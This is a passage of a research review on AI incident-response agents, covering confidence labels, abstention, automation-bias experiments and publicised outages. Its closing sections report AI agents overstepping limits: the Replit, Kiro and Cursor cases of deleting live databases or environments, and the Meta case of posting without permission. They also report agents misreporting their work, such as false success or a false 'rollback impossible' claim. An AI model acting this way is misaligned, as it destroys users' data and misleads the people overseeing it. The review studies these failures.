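| All | High | High | Very High |

The rule always gives the same label for the same record, and an engineer can check it. But the label doesn't depend on the diagnosis itself. If every query succeeds but the agent misreads all the results, the label is still High or Very High.

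Senja and colleagues couldn't measure how often that happens, because ARGUS named the right cause in all ten of their test faults. In a more detailed grading, however, the graders rated two of the ten diagnoses as only partly correct, one of them because the agent had missed a reference to a settings file. The rule gives both a Very High, because every tool call had succeeded and all three background sources had contributed. Three other diagnoses get only a High because some calls failed, yet the graders rated all three fully correct. Ten cases are far too few to show that higher confidence goes with less accurate diagnoses, but the label clearly measures something other than correctness.

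The engineers who saw the confidence label disagreed about whether it helped. Of the six interviewed, two found it useful and three either ignored it under stress or thought it harmful. One worried that a high label early in an incident would "guide the team into the wrong direction". Several wanted a rule that gaps in the evidence could lower the label but nothing could raise it above what the evidence supported. Senja and colleagues think the engineers disagreed because the label reflects the quality of the evidence, while those who dismissed it wanted to know whether the diagnosis was right. Calling it "evidence collected" instead of "confidence" would at least remove that confusion.

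Another outside signal is agreement, either across repeated runs of the agent or with a model from another company. Henry and colleagues combined both kinds of agreement into a score, along with a check that the cited evidence existed and supported the verdict. This score varied widely from case to case, unlike the model's stated confidence, but it was no better at predicting which majority-vote diagnoses were correct (AUROC 0.55), because the runs often agreed on the same wrong verdict.

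One possible explanation, from Okutomi's *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (2026), is that a confident error can be as stable as a confident right answer. Small disturbances to the inputs of three open models had no noticeably greater effect on questions that draw confident errors than on questions that draw confident right answers. The evidence is indirect because Okutomi sorted the questions by a different model's answers, but the explanation fits the Jev pipeline's results, which were the same on every attempt at a given fault.

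### Why outages make confidence hard to earn

Checking a confidence score requires many past diagnoses with known outcomes. Estimating the accuracy of diagnoses labeled 0.9 to within ten percentage points takes about 35 of them. A company with one serious outage a month would need almost three years to collect that many, even if every diagnosis got the same label, and it would probably have changed models several times by then. Zhang and colleagues could use 98,308 past incidents, but few companies have that many. Minor incidents provide data faster, but their causes may be easier to find.

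Serious outages also often involve new faults. The judge in *PACE-LM* could verify a diagnosis most directly when a known problem had recurred, and past incidents help less with a fault nobody has seen. In SREGym, Codex scored 76.5 percent on familiar kinds of fault and 25.6 percent on unfamiliar ones. A confidence label of 0.765, based on the familiar faults, would have been about 51 points too high on the unfamiliar ones, and an engineer could not have detected the error from the label alone.

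Missing telemetry causes a different problem, because an agent cannot easily allow for data that it doesn't know exists. *TriFleetRCA* (Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary, 2026) describes an early version of a diagnostic program that sometimes failed to collect the reason a container had stopped. The system had killed the container for using too much memory, but the model could see only that the container kept crashing and restarting, so it gave that symptom as the cause, with a confidence of 0.8. Collecting the missing field removed the error.

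ARGUS had a similar gap in a real incident. It correctly reported that a job had failed because the system couldn't fetch a software image. An automatic cleanup rule in the company's Amazon account had deleted the image, but ARGUS had no access to that account, and its report didn't indicate that part of the explanation was missing. Models can also make claims that go beyond the available data. Tran and colleagues attribute most of the errors in their test to made-up details and faulty reasoning where the reports gave little context.

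Even plentiful evidence can mislead if it all comes from the same source. *EviRCA* (2026), which describes another diagnostic system, attributes the difficulty of choosing between candidate causes to correlated evidence rather than missing evidence. One slow database can produce timeouts in the payment program, errors on the checkout page and a growing queue of unpaid orders. An agent that suspects the payment program may count these as three separate confirmations.

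Suppose the payment program and one other cause are equally likely at first, and each signal is three times as likely if the payment program is at fault. Three independent signals would raise the odds that it is at fault to 27 to 1, or about 96 percent. If the signals are three reports of the same delay, the odds are only 3 to 1, or 75 percent. The agent would have to know how the services depend on one another to tell which calculation applies.

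### What readers take from tone and length

Engineers also judge how likely a diagnosis is to be right by the way it is written. For *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues showed people a language model's answers to quiz and exam questions, with explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its ordinary explanations. The model's internal probabilities also distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than people did, so the probabilities contained useful information about the model's reliability that its explanations did not convey.

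The researchers then varied the explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident in an answer, even though the answer was no more accurate. When the researchers matched the wording to the model's internal confidence, so that uncertain answers were worded as uncertain, people's estimates became more accurate and they got better at spotting wrong answers.

The participants were not on-call engineers, and quiz questions come without logs. An engineer can check a diagnosis, given time, but a wrong diagnosis may look as thorough as a right one. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, machines became unreachable after an operating-system upgrade. GPT-4 attributed this to outdated firmware, explained how the conflict arose at restart and recommended an update. The real cause was a bug in how the operating system assigned processors to groups. Nothing in GPT-4's account would have seemed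 odd to an engineer who didn't already know about the bug.

Links to evidence make an analysis look more thorough, but they help only if someone follows them. Patel and colleagues tested their system on a fault in which a network rule blocked all outgoing traffic. In all 25 analyses, the model cited the resulting errors and no evidence of the block itself, although it often named the cause correctly. An engineer who followed the citations would have examined the program that the rule was breaking.

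Companies could apply the Steyvers result by having software word each diagnosis according to a confidence score. That would work only if the score separated right diagnoses from wrong ones. A constant score, such as 0.95, would make every diagnosis sound equally sure.

### When to answer "not known"

An agent can also decline to name a cause, and it should when answering would delay the engineer more, on average, than not answering. Suppose a wrong diagnosis wastes 30 minutes of the engineer's time, while "not known" loses 10 minutes because the engineer has to start without a lead. If the diagnosis has probability p of being right, answering wastes (1 − p) × 30 minutes on average. That is less than 10 minutes only when p is above two-thirds, so the agent should abstain below that. Lin and colleagues trace this kind of rule to work by Chow in 1970. They also describe a version that accounts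 for the engineer's skill, in which the agent hands over a case when its own expected loss exceeds the engineer's expected loss plus the loss from asking.

The rule needs a trustworthy p. An agent that always states 0.95 will never abstain, and one that always states 0.56 will always abstain.

Without good confidence scores, a company can tell the model to abstain when it lacks information, but this loses right answers along with wrong ones. Okutomi gave GPT-4.1-mini, an older model, 532 factual yes-or-no questions. When it had to answer all of them, it got about 340 right and made about 112 errors with a stated confidence of at least 0.8. When it could abstain, those confident errors fell to about 15, but it answered only 43 percent of the questions and got about 169 right. Allowing it to abstain prevented about 134 errors of all kinds but lost about 171 right answers, which is worthwhile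 only if an error does more harm than a right answer does good.

Henry and colleagues found a worse tradeoff with their system, which could answer "insufficient evidence". All 104 of their test cases contained a confirmed failure. A single run missed 22 of these failures, 4 of them with an "insufficient evidence" verdict. A majority vote over three runs favored that cautious answer and missed 52 failures, half of them with "insufficient evidence" verdicts.

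Their test couldn't show the benefits of abstaining, because it included no case where abstaining was right. The researchers describe such a case elsewhere in the study, in which a recording stopped partway through a device's login. The human expert correctly called it inconclusive, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 concluded that the password was wrong. That diagnosis would have sent someone to fix a password that may have been fine.

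An agent may also need to say that nothing is broken. In *Causely* (2026), a vendor's study of its own product, researchers asked Codex for the root cause of an incident that did not exist. Codex found connection errors in a checkout service's logs and blamed another program's restart, which had happened 74 minutes earlier. The question implied that there was a cause, and old logs nearly always contain something that looks like one. An agent triggered by an alarm can be misled in the same way, because some alarms are false.

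A bare "not known" gives the engineer little to work with. ARGUS's instructions are more useful because they require the agent to write "Unknown" where it has no evidence and to list the signals it couldn't retrieve. The surrounding software also rejects a report that lacks the minimum evidence for its type of alert, which for a program that keeps crashing is its current state and logs. These rules catch failed queries and skipped checks, but they missed the deleted image because nobody had listed the Amazon account as something to check.

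The confidence below which the agent abstains should also be higher when it can act. Lin and colleagues point out that handing over to a person is most valuable before an irreversible action. If a wrong repair would waste ten hours and asking an engineer first would take ten minutes, the agent should go ahead only when it is more than 98 percent likely to be right. A team with a few dozen past diagnoses could not establish that the agent is right 98 percent of the time when it states a confidence of 0.98.

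## What does a wrong machine diagnosis do to human judgment?

Experiments going back to the 1990s suggest that people who get wrong advice from a machine often do worse than people who get no advice, even when the evidence against it is on the same screen. Psychologists call this automation bias, which means relying on a machine's advice, or its silence, instead of checking for oneself. An on-call engineer may therefore struggle to spot and ignore a wrong diagnosis when the agent's stated confidence is a poor guide, even with the telemetry available.

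Most of these experiments used simulated flights or hospital cases, not outages. But they compare people with and without the machine on the same problem, which an outage report can't do.

### Thirty pilots and a storm over Texas

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked 30 airline pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying, to reroute simulated flights around bad weather. Each pilot used one of three versions of a planning tool, with ten pilots per version. In the first, the pilot sketched a route on a map, and the computer calculated the fuel and arrival time. The second could also find a route on request, within limits the pilot set for turbulence and rain. The third proposed a route as soon as the case loaded. All three versions gave access to the same weather data and let pilots sketch alternatives.

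On a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the computer suggested a poor route because it treated the forecast as certain. The route went east through a gap between two severe thunderstorms that might grow together. One of the ten pilots who had to sketch their own route chose to go through the gap, compared with three of the ten who could ask the computer for a route and four of the ten who got the suggestion automatically. With groups this small, the difference between one and four could easily be chance. The record of what the pilots looked at and said as they worked is more informative.

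The pilots who got the automatic suggestion did not accept it blindly. Nine of the ten worked out routes on both sides of the storms, compared with five of the ten who only sketched. But several held their own alternative, a western route, to a stricter standard than the computer's suggestion. They rejected it solely because part of it had moderate turbulence, then took the eastern route because it was the one left, without considering that the storms might not follow the forecast. One of them said afterward that he preferred the western route.

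An easier case shows more clearly how this happened. All 30 pilots went north of a storm, and 18 of the 20 with a route-finding computer took its route, which turned south close to the storm's forecast edge. Only two of the ten sketchers chose that route, and six stayed farther away. The sketchers had to build their routes one leg at a time, so they zoomed in on the point where the plane would turn. There they saw how near the storm would be and began to wonder whether the forecast was wrong. Most of the pilots with the computer checked the finished route on a map of the whole country, where it looked fine.

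The tool changed which display the pilots opened, and the display changed what they worried about, so Layton and colleagues think "overreliance" is too shallow an explanation. The researchers had made the same mistake when they designed the easier case, because they didn't foresee that the sketchers would allow for an error in the forecast.

The computer also prevented mistakes. In another case, four of the ten sketchers flew south into headwinds, which used about 3 percent more fuel and took eight minutes longer. Three sketchers had never opened the wind display. Nineteen of the 20 pilots with computer-generated routes went north. On the San Antonio flight, one sketcher went around the entire storm and used 24 percent more fuel than the sensible western route.

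### Missed events and wrong instructions

The pilots had to judge whether a plan was good. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) studied a simpler task, in which the right answer was always visible. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the design and numbers for what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the plane passed a marked point. Half also had an automated monitor that announced each event and told them what to do. The experimenters warned this group that the monitor could be wrong but that the gauges and map never were.

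In 100 events, the monitor failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six. Missing a problem because the machine did not report it is an error of omission, and following a wrong instruction is an error of commission. Students with the monitor missed an average of 2.44 of the unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions on average. Only one student followed none of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

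The students underestimated the monitor's reliability, putting it at about 82 percent when it was actually 94 percent. So a warning that an AI incident responder makes mistakes, or even a belief that it makes many, may not be enough to make an engineer check its work.

The average scores show both effects. The middle row of the table comes from subtracting the first row from the last.

| Events | Correct responses with the monitor | Correct responses without it |
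|---|---|---|
| 88 with correct advice | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 12 with missing or wrong advice | 5.64 | 11.83 |
| All 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The abstract of the 1999 paper states that the unaided students did better. In the NASA report, they did better on the 12 events where the monitor failed, but the students with the monitor did better overall. A company that looked only at the overall results would conclude that the monitor was a success. It would miss that students with the monitor got fewer than half of those 12 events right, while unaided students got nearly all of them right.

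Faulty automation can mislead professionals too. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had airline pilots fly simulated scenarios in which the automation sometimes failed. Trying to make the pilots feel accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who reported feeling accountable regardless of the experiment checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but careful pilots may simply be more likely to report feeling that way. Some pilots also remembered seeing cues that they expected but that had never appeared. An engineer who has accepted a wrong diagnosis could similarly believe they saw a graph that confirmed it when they hadn't.

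*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of studies, found that both novices and experts monitor automation too loosely when other tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice does not fix this. An on-call engineer who is also answering questions in the incident chat and updating the status page faces the same risk.

### Nurses with misleading predictions

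The best modern evidence comes from a hospital experiment published in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025. Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) give their own account of it in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*. Woods also described fixation errors, with De Keyser, in 1990.

In the experiment, 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses each reviewed ten past cases from intensive care. They rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. A good performance meant high concern for patients who were heading for an emergency and low concern for those who weren't. The cases came in four forms:

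- the patient's data with no help from AI;
- the data with a percentage, the AI's prediction of how likely the patient was to need emergency attention;
- the data with AI annotations that highlighted readings relevant to the patient's condition;
- the data with both the prediction and the annotations.

Participants did 53 to 67 percent better than without AI when the predictions were most correct, but 96 to 120 percent worse when the predictions were most misleading.

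Performance can fall by more than 100 percent if performance means how well someone separates the two kinds of patient. In an invented example, a nurse working alone gives emergency patients an average concern rating of 7 and the others an average of 3, a gap of 4 points. A 60 percent improvement would widen the gap to 6.4. A 110 percent loss would turn it into −0.4, so the nurse would be slightly more worried about the patients who were safe. This fits Morey and colleagues' description of misleading predictions that led participants to consistently mistake emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa.

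The predictions did the most damage on cases that the nurses would otherwise have found easy. The algorithm and the nurses had different weaknesses, so each could have covered for the other, but the nurses gave up their correct judgments. Follow-up analyses suggested that they could not reliably tell right predictions from wrong ones. Morey and colleagues believe the prediction changed how the nurses thought about the patient, not that the nurses were lazy or had deliberately handed over the decision.

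Adding annotations to the prediction made no significant difference. Annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect, so they presumably helped less when right and hurt less when wrong. In the talk *The Ironies of A^2 I^2*, Reed, an incident manager at the financial company Chime, reads the study's graph as showing that people do best when the AI explains without recommending, especially as cases get harder. But the annotations highlighted data without arguing for a conclusion, whereas an AI incident responder that explains why the database is at fault is already recommending a diagnosis.

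Another experiment supports the narrower idea that showing people evidence is safer than giving them a verdict. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people used several kinds of help from an AI fact-checker to judge whether statements were true. The analysis covered only cases where the model was unsure. The kinds of help that improved accuracy most when the AI was right also reduced it most when the AI was wrong, so they brought no overall gain. Showing only the search results and the evidence from them helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong (64.0 percent accuracy, compared with 61.5 percent unaided). During an outage, however, an agent investigating a suspected database fault will mostly collect evidence about the database, so even a bare list of its findings can steer the reader.

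### How often must the agent be right?

Good advice and bad advice can be weighed against each other. Suppose correct advice improves an engineer's performance by g, wrong advice worsens it by l, and the agent is right with probability p. The average effect is

p × g − (1 − p) × l

This is positive only when

p > l / (g + l)

If a mistake hurts as much as a correct answer helps, the agent has to be right more than half the time to help overall, and more often than that if mistakes hurt more.

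The nurse study suggests round numbers of g = 60 and l = 110, which give 110 / 170, or about 65 percent. These numbers are illustrative, because they come from the cases where predictions were most correct and most misleading, and most advice falls somewhere in between. Also, g and l may be percentages of different baselines, since nurses found some cases much easier than others. If so, adding them is not strictly valid.

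Skitka's experiment makes the calculation cleaner because it measured both effects on the same scale. Correct advice raised the students' accuracy from 81.6 to 94.4 percent, a gain of 12.7 points after rounding. Missing or wrong advice lowered it from 98.6 to 47.0 percent, a loss of 51.6 points. The monitor therefore had to be right on about 80 percent of events for the gains to offset the losses. It was right on 88 percent, so it helped on average. The 80 percent figure is also approximate, partly because the scoring of unannounced events was more lenient.

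The monitor needed to be more accurate than the nurses' AI because unaided students were already good at the task and had little to gain. By the same reasoning, an agent has to be very accurate to help an expert with a familiar service, but a less accurate one might still help a new engineer who would struggle alone.

The effect of advice can also vary widely between types of incident, which an average doesn't show. If g = 60, l = 110 and Codex is as accurate as it was in SREGym, its advice would improve performance by 20 percent on familiar kinds of fault (76.5 percent right) and worsen it by 66 percent on unfamiliar ones (25.6 percent right). A company whose incidents were mostly familiar would benefit overall, but its engineers would do worse on the faults they knew least about.

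The formula also holds g and l constant, though they may change as the agent improves. Reed describes a paper in which Mica Endsley, who studies how people keep track of changing situations, argues that people get worse at compensating for an AI's shortcomings as the AI becomes more capable. If engineers check less after a run of correct diagnoses, each mistake does more damage. If l rose from 110 to 180, the break-even accuracy would rise from 65 to 75 percent, and an agent that had improved from 70 to 74 percent would have gone from slightly helpful to slightly harmful.

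Finally, the formula treats one large loss as equivalent to several small ones. A company might reasonably refuse an agent that saves ten minutes in each of 50 incidents and then prolongs one serious outage by eight hours, even though it saves a little time on average.

### How the diagnosis changes the investigation

Engineers who start from a graph form the first explanation themselves and know how little evidence supports it. If they start from a finished investigation, as the Kiro team's engineers do, the agent has already supplied what Klein calls a frame, the explanation they use to interpret the data.

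The frame then affects what engineers check. In Palcuie's cache outage, an engineer who reads that the service is short of capacity will probably look at traffic and server load, which may both be high, rather than the cache hit rate. Similarly, the pilots who checked the computer's route on the national map were looking at a scale where the problem was invisible.

Palcuie says that new members of the team are immediately "swayed" by Claude's capacity diagnosis. Palcuie, having seen the same outage many times, isn't. The experiments give little evidence that experience in general protects people. Layton and colleagues found no apparent relationship between the pilots' performance and their flying experience. Morey and colleagues say that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes. Knowing this particular fault may be what protects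 Palcuie, and a senior engineer who had never seen it could be misled as easily as a newcomer.

But Palcuie also describes a case in which Claude helped a teammate who had joined two or three months earlier and had not yet trained for on-call work. The teammate gave Claude the logs from a series of crashes, and Claude found the file, the line and the error message before Palcuie had finished reading two pages of logs. Palcuie thinks the newcomer was faster because they didn't have the habit of reading logs by hand. Anyone could look up the fact Claude had located, but in the cache case Claude had interpreted a graph, and a newcomer would have had to know what else to look at to check that interpretation.

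Checking a diagnosis takes time, so people are more likely to accept a long one without good reason. In Salter (2026), *'My Boss Wants Me to Pick an AI SRE Tool'*, an edited question-and-answer session, somebody asked whether second-guessing an AI differs from second-guessing a colleague. John Allspaw, who wrote the Etsy thesis, answered that engineers do judge what their colleagues say during an incident, and that their trust depends on their past experience with the person, what that person said earlier in the incident, and how they explain their reasoning.

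Beth Adele Long, who answered questions alongside Allspaw, added that people are intuitively good at judging one another. They give more weight to an engineer who has known the system for five years than to a new hire, and more to someone who rarely speaks up than to someone who is "often wrong, never in doubt". Long puts AI in the last group. Long has also found that evaluating an AI's "wall of text" during an incident takes much more effort than judging a colleague's brief remark.

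This is professional opinion, not experimental evidence, and the contrast may be too sharp. A team that uses one agent for months can learn where it tends to fail, as Palcuie has. All six engineers interviewed by Senja and colleagues said they would extend their trust only as correct results accumulated. But a colleague's reputation also reflects which subjects they know well, not only how often they are right. An agent writes in the same fluent style about a database it has seen a hundred times and one it has never seen. Reed makes a related point about voice. When an engineer says "I think we should do this", listeners can hear how sure they are, but readers of an AI's text have to imagine the tone.

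One of Senja's engineers said they would fully trust the agent if it did not recommend fixes, because "it would only be telling me what is happening, not what to do". The nurse study suggests this distinction offers less protection than it seems to. The AI in that study only predicted how likely an emergency was, without recommending any action, and that was enough to reverse the nurses' judgment of easy cases.

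An agent can also mislead an engineer who asks it to confirm a theory. Reed describes the familiar experience of telling an AI it is wrong, being told "you're absolutely right", and then getting a worse suggestion. An agent that changes its answer this easily may also agree with an engineer's first guess, and the engineer may treat that agreement as a second opinion.

An agent's agreement with an engineer's theory can be much weaker evidence if the agent has already heard the theory, even if its reply is word for word the same. In an invented example, an engineer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a recent deployment caused the outage. An agent that hasn't heard this theory would blame the deployment 70 percent of the time if it was the cause and 10 percent of the time if it wasn't. If the agent blames it, the engineer can reasonably raise the probability to about 88 percent. Now suppose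 the engineer mentions the theory first, and the agent agrees 90 percent of the time when the theory is right and 60 percent of the time when it is wrong. Its agreement should then raise the probability only to 60 percent.

### People also reject good advice

In addition to automation bias, there is underreliance, in which people ignore a machine that is right. *Log-Insight* (2026), which describes a diagnostic system in use at a company, reports that engineers were at first reluctant to act on AI summaries during serious outages. The system overcame this reluctance by listing the exact evidence behind each hypothesis. For example, one report showed that a machine's address appeared in 15.3 percent of the error logs and in none of the logs of successful requests. Engineers could verify such a number in under 30 seconds, but verifying it does not establish that the machine caused the outage.

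In some settings, people catch most of the machine's mistakes. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested people who checked court cases against a list of legal requirements. Reviewers with AI help caught most of its wrong recommendations, adopted most of its correct ones, and generally did better than either unaided people or the AI alone. One possible reason is that each requirement poses a narrow question that a reviewer can settle from the case file. An incident responder faces a much more open question, such as why checkout is failing.

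Two other experiments found no clear harm from AI assistance. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) showed people a model's two most likely answers to questions on which the model was unsure. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model had got right and did not fall on those it had got wrong, although people who saw the model's output still adopted its wrong answers more often than not. These questions were probably hard for people too, so the participants had fewer correct judgments to lose than the nurses did. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people predicted incomes and repeat offending with the help of a machine's predictions. Adding a language model's written analysis did not significantly change their accuracy or how often they wrongly followed or rejected the prediction.

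So the loss from wrong advice varies widely from task to task, and the nurses' loss may be near the high end of the range. Wrong advice does the most harm when people would have been right without it and cannot easily check it.

General distrust is a poor remedy. Suppose engineers ignored a random half of the agent's diagnoses. Using the nurse figures, g would fall from 60 to 30 and l from 110 to 55. The break-even accuracy would still be 65 percent, because the engineers would have ignored right and wrong diagnoses in the same proportion. To lower it, they have to reject a larger share of the wrong diagnoses than of the right ones.

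### From wards and cockpits to outages

Nobody appears to have published a controlled experiment in which on-call engineers received wrong AI diagnoses. The closest work is about debugging. In *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025), programmers tried to repair faulty programs with or without a language model. Those without it solved more tasks correctly and got fewer wrong. Some of those with it fell into "hallucination loops", in which the model kept giving wrong advice and the programmer kept following it. The researchers caution that the totals are too coarse to show that AI help is harmful, and the model seemed to help somewhat on easier tasks. Models have become much better at programming since then.

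Security teams, like on-call engineers, investigate large numbers of alerts, many of them false. Over-reliance was a central concern in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a study of security staff's views on language models. But people are poor judges of whether a tool is helping them. Allspaw cites a 2025 study by METR, an organization that evaluates AI, in which software developers took 19 percent longer with AI tools while believing the tools had made them 20 percent faster. Those tools are now out of date, but the gap between the developers' beliefs and their measured speed is a good reason not to rely on surveys of engineers.

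Some features of outages probably make automation bias worse than it was in the experiments. Skitka's students could see the correct gauges, while an engineer often has to know which query to write before seeing any contrary evidence. The agent also gives the engineer a written argument, often with links, and answers follow-up questions just as fluently, whereas the nurses saw only a single percentage.

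Other differences from the nurse study should help engineers catch a wrong diagnosis. Engineers can often test a diagnosis by undoing a change and watching the errors, while the nurses rated past cases and couldn't try a treatment. Engineers also work in groups, so someone who hasn't read the agent's report may be investigating a different cause. And most participants in the study were students, who may have been less willing than a senior engineer to overrule a machine, although Morey and colleagues would not rely on that difference.

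The effect probably runs in the same direction during outages, because it appears among students, pilots and nurses using very different kinds of machine, but its size can't be carried over from those groups. A company could measure the size by giving engineers recorded incidents with a right diagnosis, a wrong one or none, and comparing how long they take to find the true cause.

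## What has happened when wrong AI advice or action reached live systems?

Evidence about live systems comes mostly from press reports, company rebuttals and users' posts. No company appears to have published a full timeline like Cloudflare's for an outage in which an AI agent named the wrong cause and someone acted on it. Several public cases are similar, but in the best-known ones the company and the press disagree about how much the AI contributed.

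### Amazon's retail site, March 2026

Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity incidents in one week at the start of March 2026, according to a Financial Times count cited in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). The longest was a six-hour outage on Thursday, March 5, when shoppers could not check out, see prices or open their account information. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* cites reports that Amazon lost 6.3 million orders in this outage and another 120,000 on March 2, when the checkout page showed wrong delivery times.

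Amazon agreed in a public statement that wrong AI advice played a part in one of the incidents. It said that an engineer had followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon didn't identify the incident in the statement or say what the engineer had asked. It also didn't say whether the engineer was responding to an outage or making a routine change, so this may not have been a misdiagnosis.

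Nothing published connects the advice to the six-hour outage in particular. The headline of Roytburg's article blames the advice for the site crashing, but the article doesn't say which incident the advice caused. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes an outage with the same symptoms, which Amazon put down to "a software code deployment". Amazon also says none of the incidents involved AI-written code.

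The main dispute is whether the incidents formed a pattern. According to the Financial Times, an internal Amazon document written for a meeting about the outages originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in incidents since the third quarter of the previous year, but someone deleted that line before the meeting. Amazon says that the incidents were unrelated and that the newspaper has corrected some of its original claims. Without the document, outsiders can't tell whether the line was deleted because it was wrong or because it was embarrassing.

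Amazon also says that the cause of the one incident was "unrelated to AI", and that its systems let a user error have a broader impact than it should have. Both this and the sentence about the wiki can be true. Missing safeguards explain why one engineer's mistake spread so far, and the source of the mistake hardly affects that explanation. But the advice is part of the reason the engineer made the mistake. A reviewer listing contributing factors would record both the missing safeguards and the advice, along with the wiki page that nobody had updated.

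The engineer might have made the same mistake by reading the wiki directly. But someone who opens an old page can often see its date and author, and perhaps a colleague's comment that it no longer applies. An AI tool that restates the page may leave all of that out. Amazon hasn't said whether its tool linked to the page.

A similar incident happened at Meta in 2026. An engineer asked a technical question on an internal forum, a colleague had an AI agent analyze it, and the agent posted an answer without permission, according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*. Acting on the answer exposed internal data to engineers who weren't authorized to see it. The exposure lasted almost two hours, according to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), which quotes Meta as saying that "no user data was mishandled". Meta gave the incident its second-highest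 severity rating. At both companies, a person carried out the harmful step, so the harm didn't depend on the AI having permission to change anything.

### The rollback that worked

Vanlightly's *Remediation* describes an incident in July 2025, when the software investor Jason Lemkin was using Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs code for its users. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning nothing should change, but the agent deleted his production database. It then told him that a rollback was impossible and the data was gone for good. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and recovered his data.

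The deletion attracted most of the attention, but the agent's second mistake, saying the deletion couldn't be undone, is closer to a confident misdiagnosis. It could have done more lasting harm than the deletion, because Lemkin could undo the deletion only if he didn't believe the agent. Vanlightly doesn't explain why the agent got this wrong. The agent may have had no information about Replit's restore feature and relied on what is true of many databases without a backup.

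The claim was also quick to test. If rebuilding the data would take 80 hours of work and trying a rollback takes ten minutes, the rollback is worth trying when its chance of success is better than about 1 in 480. It is therefore worth trying even if an agent is 95 percent sure it will fail. The exception is a restore that could overwrite the remaining data, which the user should copy first.

Vanlightly came across another case a few days later, which shows how an agent can lose track of the system it is supposed to repair. A user asked Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked. It moved the files one by one to the folder that didn't exist, which destroyed them. It then listed the old folder, found it empty and reported success.

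The agent would have seen an empty old folder whether the move had worked or the files were gone. Listing the new folder would have shown which explanation was right, much as the cache hit rate would have in Palcuie's outage. When the user asked for the files back, the agent looked for them in a place that had never existed. Vanlightly concludes that agents may be poor at repairing their own damage, because whatever led them to cause it also misleads them during the repair. That worry is reasonable for an agent continuing the same session, but a person, or a fresh session that begins by checking what is on the disk, doesn't start with the same false belief.

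### The AWS cost tool, December 2025

In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, stopped working in one of Amazon's two cloud regions in mainland China. An Amazon spokesperson confirmed the interruption to Reuters. Most other details come from four people who spoke to the Financial Times and from Amazon's replies.

The Financial Times's sources said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, according to GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools*. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the servers and settings the service ran on. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* quotes one source as saying that the engineers had let the agent "resolve an issue without intervention", which would mean Kiro was attempting a repair.

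Amazon blames a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) and says that a person using any tool could have had the same problem. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon told the Financial Times the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorization by default. According to The Decoder, the company called AI's involvement a coincidence and said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools.

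| Question | Financial Times' sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| How long did it last? | 13 hours | It was "brief" |
| What went wrong? | Kiro chose to delete and rebuild the environment | A user misconfigured the access controls |
| Why could it happen? | Engineers let the agent work without intervention | The engineer had broader permissions than expected |
| Was there a second incident involving AI tools? | Yes | Not at AWS |

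The last row is less contradictory than it first seemed. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in the company.

The two accounts may also be compatible on the remaining points, since Amazon doesn't deny in its published statement that Kiro deleted the environment. The permissions explain how Kiro could delete it, but not why it did. An engineer with the same permissions could have done the same by hand, as Amazon says, though an experienced one would probably have tried a smaller change first.

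It is still unclear whether this was a misdiagnosis, because nobody has published what problem Kiro was trying to solve. Deleting and rebuilding is a normal remedy for a test environment, since software can recreate one from a written description in minutes. Kiro may have been wrong about the fault, or mistaken a live system for a disposable one, or found the right fault and chosen a remedy out of all proportion to it. AWS wrote an internal report but never made it public, according to TechRadar. (The triage agent that Somarouthu describes runs on Kiro too, but it does almost nothing except read data.)

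### Live data mistaken for a copy

The clearest public case of an agent making a harmful repair happened at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies. On April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a private copy of the service for testing, when it found that some login credentials didn't match. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that the agent searched unrelated files instead of stopping, and found an access token with broad permissions. The agent then tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. That volume held the live database and the recent backups. The deletion took nine seconds, and PocketOS eventually recovered its data.

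The credential problem was real, but the AI agent's fix had effects far outside the test environment. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published what he called the agent's written confession. The Verge, in *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"*, advises caution about the details because some come from the chatbot itself. The record of the commands the agent ran is better evidence of what happened than its explanation.

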